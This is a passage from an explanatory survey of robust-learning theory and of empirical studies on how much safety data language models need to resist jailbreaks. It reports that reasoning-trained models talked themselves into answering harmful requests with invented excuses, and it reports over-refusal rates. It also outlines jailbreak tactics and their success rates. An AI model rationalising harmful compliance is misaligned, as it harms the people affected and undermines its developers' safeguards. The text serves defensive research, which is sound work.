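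Applied to refusal, their construction works roughly as follows. It starts with 300 harmful requests, each with an enormous supply of rewordings. Every classifier in the class refuses all 300 requests in their original wording, but for 100 of them it answers one particular rewording. The class contains a classifier for every possible choice of those 100 requests, and no two classifiers answer the same rewording. The VC dimension is 1, because if one classifier answers two given rewordings, no other classifier answers either of them, so the class can't produce all four combinations of labels.

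Now suppose that users send only 200 of these requests. One classifier has all its flaws on the other 100 and so makes no robust errors, but the training data doesn't show which 200 requests users send. The learner gets 100 examples, all different. It can choose a classifier with no flaws on those 100, but the 100 flaws must then lie among the remaining 200 requests, and users send half of those. Since the data doesn't show which half, about 50 flaws fall on requests that users send. This gives a robust error of 50/200, or 25%, although the ordinary error is zero even without training.

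More examples would help in this case, but for a larger version of the construction, the larger sample is also too small. For every sample size, Montasser and colleagues give a class on which any proper learner has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They also combine these classes into a single class, still of VC dimension 1, that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples.

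A majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class solves the problem. Since no two share a flaw, any rewording fools at most one of them, and the majority refuses every version of every request. The vote itself doesn't belong to the class, because every classifier in the class has 100 flaws. A learner that may return such a vote is called improper.

Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner can succeed for every class of finite VC dimension $v$ and every perturbation set. Their learner used boosting, which trains classifiers in sequence and gives more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. But their bound on the number of examples was $v\,v^*/\varepsilon$ up to logarithms, where $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension.

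The dual VC dimension, $v^*$, swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers that can give every possible combination of answers as the input varies. For example, if two classifiers refuse requests at danger-score thresholds of 30 and 50, some requests are refused by both, some by neither, and some only by the classifier with the lower threshold. The classifier with the higher threshold never refuses alone, so the dual VC dimension is 1. For many natural classes $v^*$ is close to $v$, but it can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$. With $v=10$, that is 2,047, and the 2019 bound then grows with $10\times 2{,}047=20{,}470$, while the bound for ordinary learning grows with 10.

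### The gap closes in 2026

In August 2026, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed $v^*$ from the realizable bound. A month later Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, published an independent proof of the same result by a different method. In both, an improper learner needs

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

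examples, whatever the perturbation set. This matches ordinary learning up to a constant, and nobody can improve on it in general, because ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker can't change anything. Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex in developing several of the ideas and proofs.

Hanneke and Shaeiri also settled the agnostic case. If the best classifier in the class has robust error $R^\star$, their learner's robust error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

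$$R^\star + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^\star\,(v+\log(1/\delta))}{m}}+\frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. In the worst case this takes order $(v+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples, again the same as ordinary learning. Montasser's agnostic bound has extra logarithmic factors.

The voting learner improves most on a single robust classifier when the attacker has many options, because the number of examples it needs doesn't grow with the number of rewordings. If each request has at most $k$ rewordings, robust empirical risk minimisation works, and Montasser cites an earlier bound of about $v\log k/\varepsilon$ examples for it. For a million rewordings, $\log k$ is about 14. If the attacker could send any text of 100 word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, $\log k$ would be about 1,080.

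### How bagging works

Both proofs use a version of bagging, a method from the 1990s that trains the same kind of model on many random samples of one dataset and combines the results. Montasser's version has four steps:

1. Pick a length $t$ at random between a quarter of the dataset and all but one of its examples, and keep only the first $t$ examples.
2. Draw $t$ examples from these at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and roughly 37% don't appear at all.
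3. Run robust empirical risk minimisation on the sample to get one classifier.
4. Repeat the first three steps many times, then label each new input by majority vote.

Hanneke and Shaeiri use a simpler sampling rule, which they call binomial bagging. It keeps or drops each example by a separate fair coin toss. In its exact form, their learner trains a separate classifier on each of the $2^m$ subsets of the data and takes their majority vote.

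Voting helps because the attacker has to commit to one rewording. Suppose that 100 classifiers each have a different weak spot on the same request. An attacker who faces any one of them can find its weak spot and win, so each classifier on its own has a robust error on that request. Against the vote, each rewording fools only one classifier in 100. In Montasser's notation, with $h_S$ for the classifier trained on sample $S$, the difference lies in the order of two operations:

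$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb E_S\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal U(x)}\mathbb 1[h_S(z)\ne y]\Big]}_{\text{one classifier: may never approach zero}}\qquad
\underbrace{\mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal U(x)}\mathbb P_S\big(h_S(z)\neq y\big)\Big]}_{\text{many classifiers: order } v/m\text{, up to a logarithm}}$$

On the left, the attacker sees the classifier and then picks the rewording. On the right, the attacker picks one rewording to use against all of the classifiers.

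### Why the vote makes few mistakes

Hanneke and Shaeiri use a short counting argument to prove that, in the realizable case, weak spots are spread out enough for this to work.

Suppose we remove one of $m$ examples, train the full vote on the rest, and let the attacker try every allowed rewording of the removed example. We repeat this for each example, and let $q$ be the number of examples on which the attacker wins. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that $q\le 60v$, however large $m$ is. A removed example is no different from a new one, because all are independent draws from the same distribution. The expected robust error is therefore at most $60v/m$.

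For each of the $q$ failures, let $z_i$ be one rewording of example $i$ that the vote mislabels. A classifier trained on a subset that includes example $i$ labels all of its rewordings correctly, so only classifiers trained without example $i$ can mislabel $z_i$. Half of all subsets omit example $i$, and at least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets mislabel $z_i$, because their vote was wrong. So at least a quarter of all $2^m$ classifiers mislabel $z_i$.

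This holds for each of the $q$ rewordings, so the classifiers get at least $q/4$ of them wrong on average. Since no classifier can get more than $q$ wrong, at least $1/16$ of the classifiers get $q/5$ or more wrong.

Next, record each classifier's results on the $q$ rewordings as a pattern of right and wrong answers. In principle there are $2^q$ patterns, but a class of small VC dimension can't produce most of them. The Sauer–Shelah lemma, a standard result in combinatorics, limits the number to $(eq/v)^v$ when $q\ge v$. Since so few patterns are available, many subsets must share one. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ wrong answers comes from at least

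$$\frac{2^m}{16\,(eq/v)^v}$$

different subsets.

But each wrong answer in the pattern identifies an example that the subset left out. Every subset behind this pattern must omit the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most $2^{m-q/5}$ subsets do that. Putting the two counts together gives

$$2^{q/5}\;\le\;16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^{v}.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only as a power of $q$, so the inequality fails once $q$ exceeds $60v$. For $v=1$ the lemma allows only $q+1$ patterns, and the inequality $2^{q/5}\le16(q+1)$ fails for every $q\ge49$. The vote therefore makes at most 48 mistakes, regardless of the number of examples.

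The proof doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation set, because it needs only one rewording per failure, however many the attacker has. The constant is too large for planning, though, since guaranteeing 1% average robust error takes 6,000 examples for each unit of VC dimension.

The last step turns a bound on the average into one that holds with high probability. To do this, the learner trains a separate vote on the first $t$ examples for each $t$ from about $m/4$ to $m-1$, then takes a majority of those votes.

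### The cost in training runs

Nobody can train $2^m$ classifiers, but a random selection of them gives nearly the same vote. Montasser shows that on the order of $v^*+\log(1/\delta)$ training runs are enough, whereas the 2019 learner needed a number that grew as $m^v$. Bagging can also do all its runs at once, while boosting must do them in sequence.

The number of training runs, rather than the number of examples, therefore depends on the dual VC dimension, and Montasser proves that this dependence can't be removed entirely. For every VC dimension $v$ and every number of examples, he constructs a problem with dual VC dimension $v^*=2^{v+1}-1$ on which any learner that calls the robust trainer fewer than $v^*$ times has robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3. With $v=10$, 2,046 training runs can be too few even with a billion examples.

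In the proof, many classifiers fit the training data equally well, but only one is perfect. The trainer is unlikely to return that one in a limited number of calls. If it instead returns fewer than $v^*$ other classifiers, then whichever they are, there are two inputs that need opposite labels but get the same label as each other from every returned classifier. The learner can do little better than guess which input needs which label, however it combines the classifiers.

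Ordinary learning has no such requirement. Montasser points to recent proofs that a majority vote of just three separately trained classifiers reaches the optimal rate in that setting. The exponential growth is also a worst case. For linear classifiers $v^*$ equals $v$, and for networks built from simple threshold units it is at most a power of $v$.

### Why the Gaussian task still needs more

The results above and those of Schmidt and colleagues are both true, because they compare different things. They seem to conflict because Schmidt and colleagues' two-cloud task takes one example without an attacker and about $\sqrt d$ examples with an attacker, and their lower bound covers every algorithm, including votes.

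Schmidt and colleagues' averaging produces a linear classifier in $d$ dimensions, and such classifiers have VC dimension $d$. The worst-case bound for a fixed error such as 1% is therefore of order $d$ examples, far more than $\sqrt d$.

| Data | Examples without an attacker | Examples under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two-cloud task | 1 | About $\sqrt d$, up to a logarithm |
| Hardest distribution for linear classifiers | Order $d$ | Order $d$ |

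At a million dimensions, $\sqrt d$ is 1,000 and $d$ is 1,000,000. The 2026 theorems concern the second row. On some distributions, linear classifiers need order $d$ examples even without an attacker, and order $d$ examples are also enough for robustness on every distribution. Ordinary learning needs unusually few examples on the two-cloud task, so an attacker can multiply that number by a thousand and still leave it far below the worst case.

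The realizable case requires a perfect classifier, and no linear classifier is perfect on two overlapping clouds. But the best one has a robust error so close to zero that Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic bound is of the same order as the realizable bound.

Refusal probably resembles the first row more than the second, because ordinary learning takes very little data, as in that row. A pretrained model learns to refuse plainly worded requests from a few hundred examples. But the VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so the worst-case bound for a large language model is in the billions of examples. An attacker could therefore raise the number of examples needed from a few hundred to a few million without contradicting the 2026 theorems. The theorems rule out the possibility that robustness needs exponentially more data in the worst case, which was one reason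 for pessimism, but they don't show that robust refusal takes as little data as plain refusal.

### Conditions that refusal training doesn't meet

The theorems also rest on assumptions that a language-model developer can't satisfy. The first is that the perturbation set is known, which isn't the case for refusal. A separate theory covers learning with an unknown perturbation set, and its results are less favourable.

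Even with a full list of allowed rewordings, the trainer would have to minimise robust errors exactly, because the counting argument requires each classifier to be right about every rewording of every example it trained on. Adversarial training only searches for rewordings that fool the current model, and the search can miss some. The agnostic version doesn't fix this, because it allows for errors that the best classifier in the class also makes, but not for errors that the search missed.

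The examples must also be independent draws from the distribution that the model will face in use. Red-team data come from hired testers and attack programs, and may cover different subjects from those real attackers ask about. Real attackers also change what they ask for after a model's release. An attacker can reword a request in any way the perturbation set allows, but the underlying requests must still come from the same distribution as the training data.

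Finally, the resulting system decides whether to refuse by a vote of separately trained models, and every model has to read each request. Running a vote of 50 models therefore takes about 50 times as much compute as running one. This would be more practical for small classifiers that screen requests than for a chatbot itself.

### Voting among real networks

Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that a practical version might still help. They ask whether adversarially training several networks on random subsets and combining them could make robustness carry over better to new data or reduce robust overfitting of the kind seen on CIFAR-10. No one seems to have published a test of the 2026 procedure on real data yet.

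The nearest experiment is much older. In *Strength in Numbers* (2018), Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and attacked them by changing each pixel by up to 8/255, refining the changes over 500 steps. A single adversarially trained network kept 44% accuracy. Averaging the predictions of two such networks, trained separately, raised this to 47%, as did using one network with about twice as many parameters. Two networks trained together, with every training attack aimed at their average prediction, reached 52%. Grefenstette and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from training the group as one model rather than from combining models that are already robust.

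Later work has often followed that route. *Learning from Peers* (2025), for example, also computes its training attacks against the whole group. Joint training can produce members that are weak alone but compensate for one another's weaknesses. In a group of four that Grefenstette and colleagues trained together, the members separately kept between 24% and 44% accuracy under their strongest attack, while the group kept about 49%. Bagging instead trains each member independently.

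The 2018 result is discouraging for bagging but isn't conclusive, because the separately trained pair saw the same images and differed only in their random starting weights, and two networks are very few for a vote. There are still reasons to expect only modest gains from bagging. Voting removes only the flaws that most members don't share, and image networks often share flaws. Each member of a bagged group also trains on only part of the data, about half of it under Hanneke and Shaeiri's rule, and CIFAR-10 already has too few images for high robust accuracy. A fair test would check whether a larger and more varied group makes up for that loss.

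## Learning from an attacker when the attacks are not known in advance

Because nobody can list the allowed rewordings of a request, a developer sees only the attacks that red teams, attack programs and ordinary users find. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) studied learners that know nothing about the perturbation set (here, the allowed rewordings) and have to learn from an attacker. The attacker may be perfect, imperfect but unchanging, or free to adapt. The learner's requirements then depend on the Littlestone dimension, which can be far larger than the VC dimension.

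### Counting corrections

Suppose an opponent presents requests one at a time. The learner answers or refuses each one, and the opponent then reveals the right response. The opponent can choose each request knowing how the learner will respond, but at least one classifier in the class must agree with every response revealed so far. The Littlestone dimension $L$ is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best learner. Each mistake gives the learner a correction, which is a labelled example that its current classifier got wrong.

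The classifiers that refuse everything at or above some danger score have VC dimension 1. Suppose there are a million of them, each with a different cut-point. The opponent begins with a request in the middle of the scale, which half of them would refuse. If the learner refuses it, the opponent reveals that it was harmless, and if the learner answers it, the opponent reveals that it was harmful. Either way, the learner has made a mistake and half a million classifiers still fit, so the opponent repeats the process with a request in the middle of those. Because a million lies between $2^{19}$ and $2^{20}$, the opponent can force 19 mistakes this way. The learner can avoid making more than 19 by responding as most of the remaining classifiers would, since each mistake then rules out at least half of them. The Littlestone dimension is therefore 19.

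Randomly drawn requests are much easier to learn from than requests chosen by an opponent. A cut-point that is slightly off makes mistakes only on the few random requests that fall between it and the right one, so the learner can tolerate a small gap. An opponent aims every request at that gap. Doubling the number of possible cut-points lets the opponent force one more correction, and if any real number can be a cut-point, the opponent can keep forcing corrections forever.

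For other classes, the best learner uses a rule that Nick Littlestone published in the 1980s. It divides the remaining classifiers into those that would refuse the request and those that would answer it, then gives the response of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension. Suppose the remaining classifiers have dimension $d$ and the learner makes a mistake. This rules out the group it followed and leaves the other, whose dimension is no larger. If that dimension were $d$, both groups would have dimension $d$, and the opponent could force one mistake on this request and $d$ more afterwards, whichever group remained. Forcing $d+1$ mistakes would contradict the definition of $d$. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension by at least one, so the learner makes at most $L$ mistakes.

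### A perfect attack oracle

An attack oracle takes a classifier and an example and returns an alteration that fools the classifier, or reports that there is none. Montasser and colleagues' simplest learner queries the oracle on each training example and corrects its classifier whenever the oracle returns an attack. It stops after a full pass without a successful attack.

Each success counts as one mistake in the game above, so there are at most $L$ successes and $L+1$ passes. At the end, the classifier has no robust errors on the training set. It also does well on new examples, roughly because it depends only on the few training examples that led to corrections. A classifier built from so few examples is unlikely to be right about all the others by luck. The learner needs

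$$m = O\!\left(\frac{L+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

examples and about $mL$ queries to the oracle.

The resulting guarantee covers every alteration in the perturbation set, but it depends on an oracle that never misses an attack. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that such an oracle is generally intractable even for simple perturbation sets. For a language model, the oracle would have to certify that no rewording of a request gets a harmful answer, which no red team can do.

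A more elaborate learner from the same paper needs a number of examples that depends only on the VC dimension $v$ and the dual VC dimension $v^*$. In exchange, it makes many more queries. The 2021 bound on queries was exponential in $v$ and $v^*$, and Montasser points out that his bagging theorem makes it polynomial:

$$2^{\tilde O(v^2 v^{*2})}\cdot L \quad\longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{poly}(v,v^*)\cdot L .$$

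The factor $L$ remains, and for some classes no learner can avoid it. Montasser and colleagues prove that with $n$ possible cut-points, every learner needs at least $\tfrac12\log_2(n-1)$ queries in the worst case, or about 10 for a million cut-points. If any real number can be a cut-point, no fixed number of queries is enough, even though the VC dimension is still 1.

The proof of this lower bound uses only two requests, one harmful and one harmless. In its example, a million texts are arranged from openly harmful to entirely innocent. The texts up to some point are rewordings of the harmful request, and the rest are rewordings of the harmless one. The learner knows both original requests and how often each occurs, but not where the dividing point lies. No number of extra copies of the original requests would help, because only attacks give information about that point.

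### An attacker that misses things but doesn't change

Real red teams and attack programs miss some attacks that would work, and Montasser and colleagues' second model allows for this. The attacker can be any procedure that takes a classifier and an example and returns an altered version of the example. The procedure may use randomness and may fail, but it can't learn or change over time.

The learner faces attacks on a series of new examples and corrects its classifier after each success. It stops when the current classifier has survived

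$$k=\frac1\varepsilon\,\log\frac L\delta$$

attacks in a row. With $L=19$, an error margin of 1% and a failure probability of 5%, $k$ is about 600. A classifier that this attacker beats more than 1% of the time would survive 600 attacks in a row with a probability of less than $0.99^{600}$, or about 0.24%. The learner goes through at most 20 classifiers, the original and one for each correction, so the chance that any bad one passes the test is below 5%. The whole process takes at most about 12,000 attacks, each on a new example. In general, the numbers of examples and attacks are both of order $L\log(L/\delta)/\varepsilon$.

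This guarantee covers only future attacks from the same attacker. For example, a model might refuse 600 times in a row when an attacker turns the request into a scene from a play, but comply every time another attacker writes it in an unusual encoding. A red team that learns from its failures also counts as a new attacker, even if its members stay the same. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that stronger or adaptive attacks later broke many defences that lacked proofs. Montasser and colleagues leave open what a learner would need to withstand attackers that differ from the one in training.

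Because the method needs only the attacker's output, a developer can train against any new attack without redesigning the learner.

### An attacker that adapts

The third model resembles a system already in use. The attacker knows the current classifier and tries to attack a stream of requests. When an attack succeeds, the learner sees the altered request and the right response, and updates its classifier. Montasser and colleagues show that at most $L$ attacks succeed, because each success is a mistake in the same game.

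The bound makes no assumption about how the attacker works. It also covers several attackers in succession, provided that some classifier in the class withstands them all, because $L$ limits the total number of successes across all attackers. With a million cut-points, that total is at most 19. Montasser and colleagues' lower bound for this model is again about 10, even if the learner is given exact information about which requests people send.

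Successful attacks can come at any time, even when their total number is limited. If at most 19 can succeed and 15 do so in the first month, the other four could still come after years without one. Each success also means that someone has already received a harmful answer. The learner has to find out about a success to learn from it, and real attackers may keep a working jailbreak to themselves.

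| Attacker | What the bound counts | Size of the bound | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect oracle | Examples | Order $(L+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ | Every allowed alteration |
| Perfect oracle | Queries | Order $L$ times the number of examples | Every allowed alteration |
| Imperfect, unchanging | Examples and attacks | Order $L\log(L/\delta)/\varepsilon$ | Future attacks from the same attacker |
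| Adaptive | Successful attacks | At most $L$ | Total successes by any attackers, at any time |

*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studied an even stronger opponent, which chooses both the underlying requests and the alterations. If the learner knows the perturbation set, the number of mistakes the opponent can force is exactly $L_{\mathcal U}$, a version of the Littlestone dimension that accounts for the perturbation set. $L_{\mathcal U}$ is never larger than $L$, because the learner could ignore the perturbation set and treat each altered request as an ordinary one.

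### Why patching may never end

These bounds depend on a learner with a limit on its mistakes, such as Littlestone's rule. Developers generally use a simpler method: they add the attacks they have found to the training data and train again. *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) proved that this can be very inefficient. It considered a learner that can call an attack oracle and can run an ordinary training procedure on any data, but can't look inside that procedure. In the worst case, the learner must call the attack oracle at least as many times as there are allowed alterations, even when the training procedure's classifiers have VC dimension 1.

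Their proof again uses two requests, this time with a pool of altered texts divided between them at random. Of the classifiers that fit the training data, the training procedure always returns one that reveals as little as possible about how the remaining texts are divided. Each attack therefore shows the learner little more than which request that attack's text belongs to, and with a million alterations the learner could need a million attacks.

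An online learner that makes at most $M$ mistakes avoids this problem. It needs at most

$$\frac{2M}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{M}{\delta}$$

examples and the same number of calls to the oracle, regardless of the number of alterations. With $M=19$ and the same error margin and failure probability as before, that is about 23,000.

Montasser and colleagues point out that adversarial training as practised fits this framework, but the training procedure in their proof is designed to be unhelpful. A language model trained on one jailbreak will usually learn something about similar ones, so patching should go better than the worst case. How much better depends on how far each correction generalises, which can only be determined by experiment.

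### Separate rules and shared features

A toy model shows how much generalisation matters. Suppose disguised requests fall into $K$ attack families, and the learner can recognise a request's family but must learn whether to refuse or answer requests in that family. A classifier is then a table with $K$ entries, one per family. If every table is possible, the opponent can force one correction in each family, so $L=K$. Once the learner has corrected its entry for a family, more variants from that family force no further corrections.

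Now suppose all $K$ families share a feature and the learner bases its response on this feature. Only two tables are possible, one that refuses all the families and one that answers them all, so one correction is enough. With 200 families, the number of corrections falls from as many as 200 to one.

Finding the right feature may also take some corrections. If one of 1,000 candidate features, each with its own table, is right, the learner can follow the majority of the remaining candidates and make at most nine mistakes, which is still far fewer than 200.

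The opponent can force corrections in this model only because some disguised requests are harmless. If all of them were harmful, the learner could refuse everything that looked disguised.

Knowing the perturbation set can have the same effect as a shared feature. Rewordings of one request all have the same right response, so if the learner knows that 200 disguised texts are such rewordings, one correction gives it the right response to all of them. This is true even if the class contains every possible table.

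Ashkezari also covers a case between full knowledge and none, in which the learner has a list of $N$ candidate perturbation sets and knows that one is right. It runs a separate learner for each candidate, follows the majority and drops those that make a mistake. When none are left, it brings them all back and starts again. Each round involves at most about $\log_2 N$ mistakes, because every mistake removes at least half of the remaining learners. The learner with the right perturbation set makes at most $L_{\mathcal U}$ mistakes in total, so there are at most $L_{\mathcal U}+1$ rounds. The total is at most about

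$$(L_{\mathcal U}+1)\log_2 N .$$

A developer might list 1,000 candidate perturbation sets, which are guesses about which disguises belong together. If one of them is correct, and one correction would be enough with the correct set known, the developer would need about 20 corrections instead of as many as 200. Ashkezari leaves open what a learner without such a list can gain from an attack oracle.

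### What this implies for red-team data

In the methods that learn from corrections, the learner changes its classifier only when an attack succeeds against the current version. A prompt that fooled an earlier version but fails now provides no correction, and neither does a variant of a corrected attack unless it still succeeds. If this carries over to language models, a good measure of a red-team dataset's value is the number of attacks that succeeded after the model had learned from the earlier ones. In the toy model, the made-up file of 10,000 prompts from ten attack families would contain at most ten corrections.

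Failed attacks are still useful for testing. The 600 failed attacks in the example above led to no corrections, but they are the evidence that the final classifier resists that attacker. If the developer brings in a different red team, the count of failed attacks has to restart from zero.

The proofs apply to idealised learners, and language models differ from them in ways that affect this advice. A neural network can lose earlier corrections while it learns new ones, unlike Littlestone's rule, which never contradicts an earlier correction. Repeating old attacks in the training data might help the network retain those corrections. A network may also need to see many variants of an attack before it learns the intended lesson rather than a few telltale words, so one correction in the theory could correspond to hundreds of training prompts.

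The bounds also assume that some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. Without this assumption, Montasser and colleagues' simpler method for the perfect oracle guarantees only that the robust error is at most about twice the best achievable, or about 10% when the best is 5%. They can get close to the best achievable error, but their bound on the number of queries then grows exponentially with the number of examples.

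A developer also cannot use $L$ to predict how many attacks a language model will need to see. A class of $N$ classifiers has a Littlestone dimension of at most $\log_2 N$, because a learner can ensure that each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining classifiers. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has at most $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so this bound only limits the number of corrections to 16 billion. The number needed in practice could be far smaller, because pretraining may already have given the model features that many attack families share.

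## How many training examples language models have needed

Several groups have trained the same language model on different numbers of safety examples, which gives some idea of how far each correction generalises. Most of the gains came early. A few hundred examples taught models to refuse plain requests, and about 2,000 brought most of the improvement against some jailbreaks. But extra examples of one kind can stop helping while the model still answers many disguised requests.

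### Plain requests

In 2023, many open models had little or no safety training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA model on 20,000 general instructions plus 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe answer, usually a refusal, written by GPT-3.5.

Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. The 13-billion-weight LLaMA and another open model, Falcon 7B, showed very similar patterns. Scores on general benchmarks didn't drop, but with 2,000 safety examples the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts in a small test of over-refusal.

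These results can't be converted into an attack success rate because Bianchi and colleagues reported average harmfulness scores, using a model that rated each answer from 0 to 4. They tested only direct requests and said they expected expert attackers to find ways to jailbreak the models.

Wording affected safety even for direct requests. Bianchi and colleagues created their training instructions by rewriting questions, changing "How do I do X?" to "Write a guide to doing X", for example. When they trained models on the original questions instead, the models complied with harmful instructions more often. Training on an equal mix of questions and instructions gave safer answers than training on questions alone. A change in grammar, without any jailbreak, was therefore enough to make the safety training less effective.

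### Plain examples against disguised requests

A model that learned to recognise harmful intent from plain examples might refuse disguised requests without training on any. Two sets of experiments provide evidence on this, one with tens of thousands of plain prompts and one with 50.

The larger set is in *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced WildJailbreak, an open collection of about 262,000 training examples in four parts.

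| Part | Examples | How the team made the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote direct requests in 13 risk categories |
| Plain harmless | 50,050 | GPT-4 wrote safe requests that resemble harmful ones |
| Disguised harmful | 82,728 | Language models rewrote the plain harmful requests with 2–7 jailbreak tactics each |
| Disguised harmless | 78,706 | The same process, applied to the plain harmless requests |

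The tactics came from real conversations with chatbots. The team collected almost 17,000 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from a lightly safety-trained model, and used GPT-4 to identify about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics in them. Grouping similar uses produced 5,688 clusters. For each disguised harmful request, the team reused the refusal that GPT-3.5 had written for the plain version, so it didn't need new refusals for the disguised versions.

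The team then fine-tuned the base Llama 2 7B model on 300,000 general examples with the refusals removed. This model gave harmful answers to 59.1% of plain harmful requests and 71.0% of disguised ones. Adding only the two plain parts of WildJailbreak cut the rate to 1.9% for plain requests, but only to 57.5% for disguised ones. The model had seen tens of thousands of plain harmful requests, so a shortage of them can't explain why it still failed on more than half of the disguised ones.

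The smaller experiment, in Yong and Bach's *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), looks more encouraging. They studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and found that training such models on mathematics, science or code can undo earlier safety training. One model, built from a 7-billion-weight Qwen, gave harmful answers to 80.2% of the 313 plain requests in the StrongREJECT test, while the original models, before reasoning training, had rates below 5%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that a request was harmful and then added an excuse for answering it, such as that the user might be a security professional.

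Yong and Bach retrained the model with 50 safety examples mixed into its 1,000 reasoning problems. The safety examples came from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 prompts, each paired with reasoning about usage policies and then a response. The rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell to 4.9%, with no loss of accuracy on mathematics and science tests. All 50 prompts were plain harmful requests, so the safety training included none of the jailbreaks used in the tests. The success rate of three simple attacks on the StrongREJECT requests still fell from 85–92% to 14–17%, and that of jailbreaks from WildJailbreak fell from 90.7% to 19.7%.

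A Llama model with 8 billion weights allows a comparison of dataset sizes:

| Safety examples | StrongREJECT, plain requests | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 94.1% |
| 50 from STAR-1 | 8.1% | 24.6% |
| All 1,000 from STAR-1 | 7.8% | 21.4% |

The difference between 8.1% and 7.8% is about one request out of 313. On WildJailbreak, the first 50 examples brought a gain of nearly 70 percentage points, and using twenty times as many added about three more. Yong and Bach conclude that safety training has to include adversarial prompts as well as plain ones.

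The order of training, as well as the number of examples, may have affected this comparison. Yong and Bach mixed safety examples with reasoning problems, whereas STAR-1's creators did the safety training afterwards, and the figure for the full set may come from a model trained in that order. The comparison still makes it unlikely that another thousand plain examples would have closed most of the remaining gap. Models of this kind can achieve rates below 20%. In the same comparison, a method called RECAP, which trains models on flawed reasoning, reached 11.3% on WildJailbreak.

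Fifty examples probably had such a large effect because they restored behavior the model had already learned. The Qwen model refused nearly all such requests before its reasoning training, and afterwards it could still label them as unsafe when asked. Fifty examples would probably have less effect on a model with no safety training.

### Adding jailbreaks to the training data

WildTeaming reports that training on the disguised parts of WildJailbreak lowered attack success on disguised requests to 2.5%, compared with 57.5% after training on plain examples. The disguised parts helped much less with direct requests, where attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time. With 50,000 examples from each of the four parts, both rates were low, at 3.1% for direct requests and 1.7% for disguised ones.

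The 1.7% may understate the rate on unfamiliar attacks, because the team produced the test prompts by the same process as the training prompts. A second test used human-written jailbreak templates from outside WildJailbreak. On that test, the rate fell from 66.0% without safety examples to 14.0% with all four parts. A larger model, with 13 billion weights, reached 10.7%. Even these templates may have been partly familiar, because the training tactics came from real users, who may have used similar tricks.

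The team also varied the number of safety examples, this time with 150,000 general ones. Adding 2,000 examples from WildJailbreak already made the model markedly safer, but it took up to 60,000 to bring the rate of satisfactory responses above 95%. That is far more than Bianchi and colleagues needed, for a harder goal. The rate combines two things that the model has to get right:

$$\text{satisfactory rate}=\tfrac12\big[(1-\text{attack success rate})+(1-\text{over-refusal rate})\big].$$

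A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores 50%. The model without safety examples would score 64.1% on the team's disguised prompts, even though 71.0% of the attacks succeeded, because it refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts. A score of 95% could mean that 10% of attacks succeed and the model refuses no harmless requests, or that 2% succeed and it refuses 8%. So 60,000 is the amount of data that gave this model a good balance, and the number needed to stop most attacks could be quite different.

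The quality of the answers mattered too. When the team replaced WildJailbreak with three existing public safety datasets, the model gave harmful answers to 66.0% of direct harmful requests, more than when it was trained with no safety examples. The team suspects this happened because two of those datasets consist of preference pairs, in which the "chosen" answer only has to be better than the other one and may still be a poor target for supervised fine-tuning.

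Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, used preference pairs as intended, with direct preference optimisation. They applied 20 styles of attack to 2,949 harmful requests, which gave 61,830 prompts including the originals. They then trained four models whose developers had already given them safety training: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion.

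Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained each of four models on its own set of between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs of answers. Each set included only prompts that had drawn an unsafe answer from that model. Each pair had that unsafe answer as the rejected one and a safe answer from another model as the chosen one. This resembles the corrections in the theory of online learning, where the learner learns only from successful attacks. But the researchers chose the prompts once, before training, so some of them may have stopped working as the model improved.

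The test set covered three broad topics and nine attack styles that were held out of training. One of those styles comes from the same attack method as two of the training styles, so at least one test was closer to the training data than it appears. For three of the models, most of the improvement came within the first 2,000 pairs. The exception was the smaller Qwen, which kept improving roughly in proportion to the number of pairs. After training on all the pairs, attacks on the models succeeded 10–30% less often than before. Training cost about $3 for a small model and $20 for a large one.

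Model family affected safety more than model size did. After training on 1,000 pairs, the 8-billion-weight Llama was safer than the 72-billion-weight Qwen, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the developers' technical reports to explain why. They also found that adding pairs helped more than adding topics or attack styles, contrary to some earlier work on variety.

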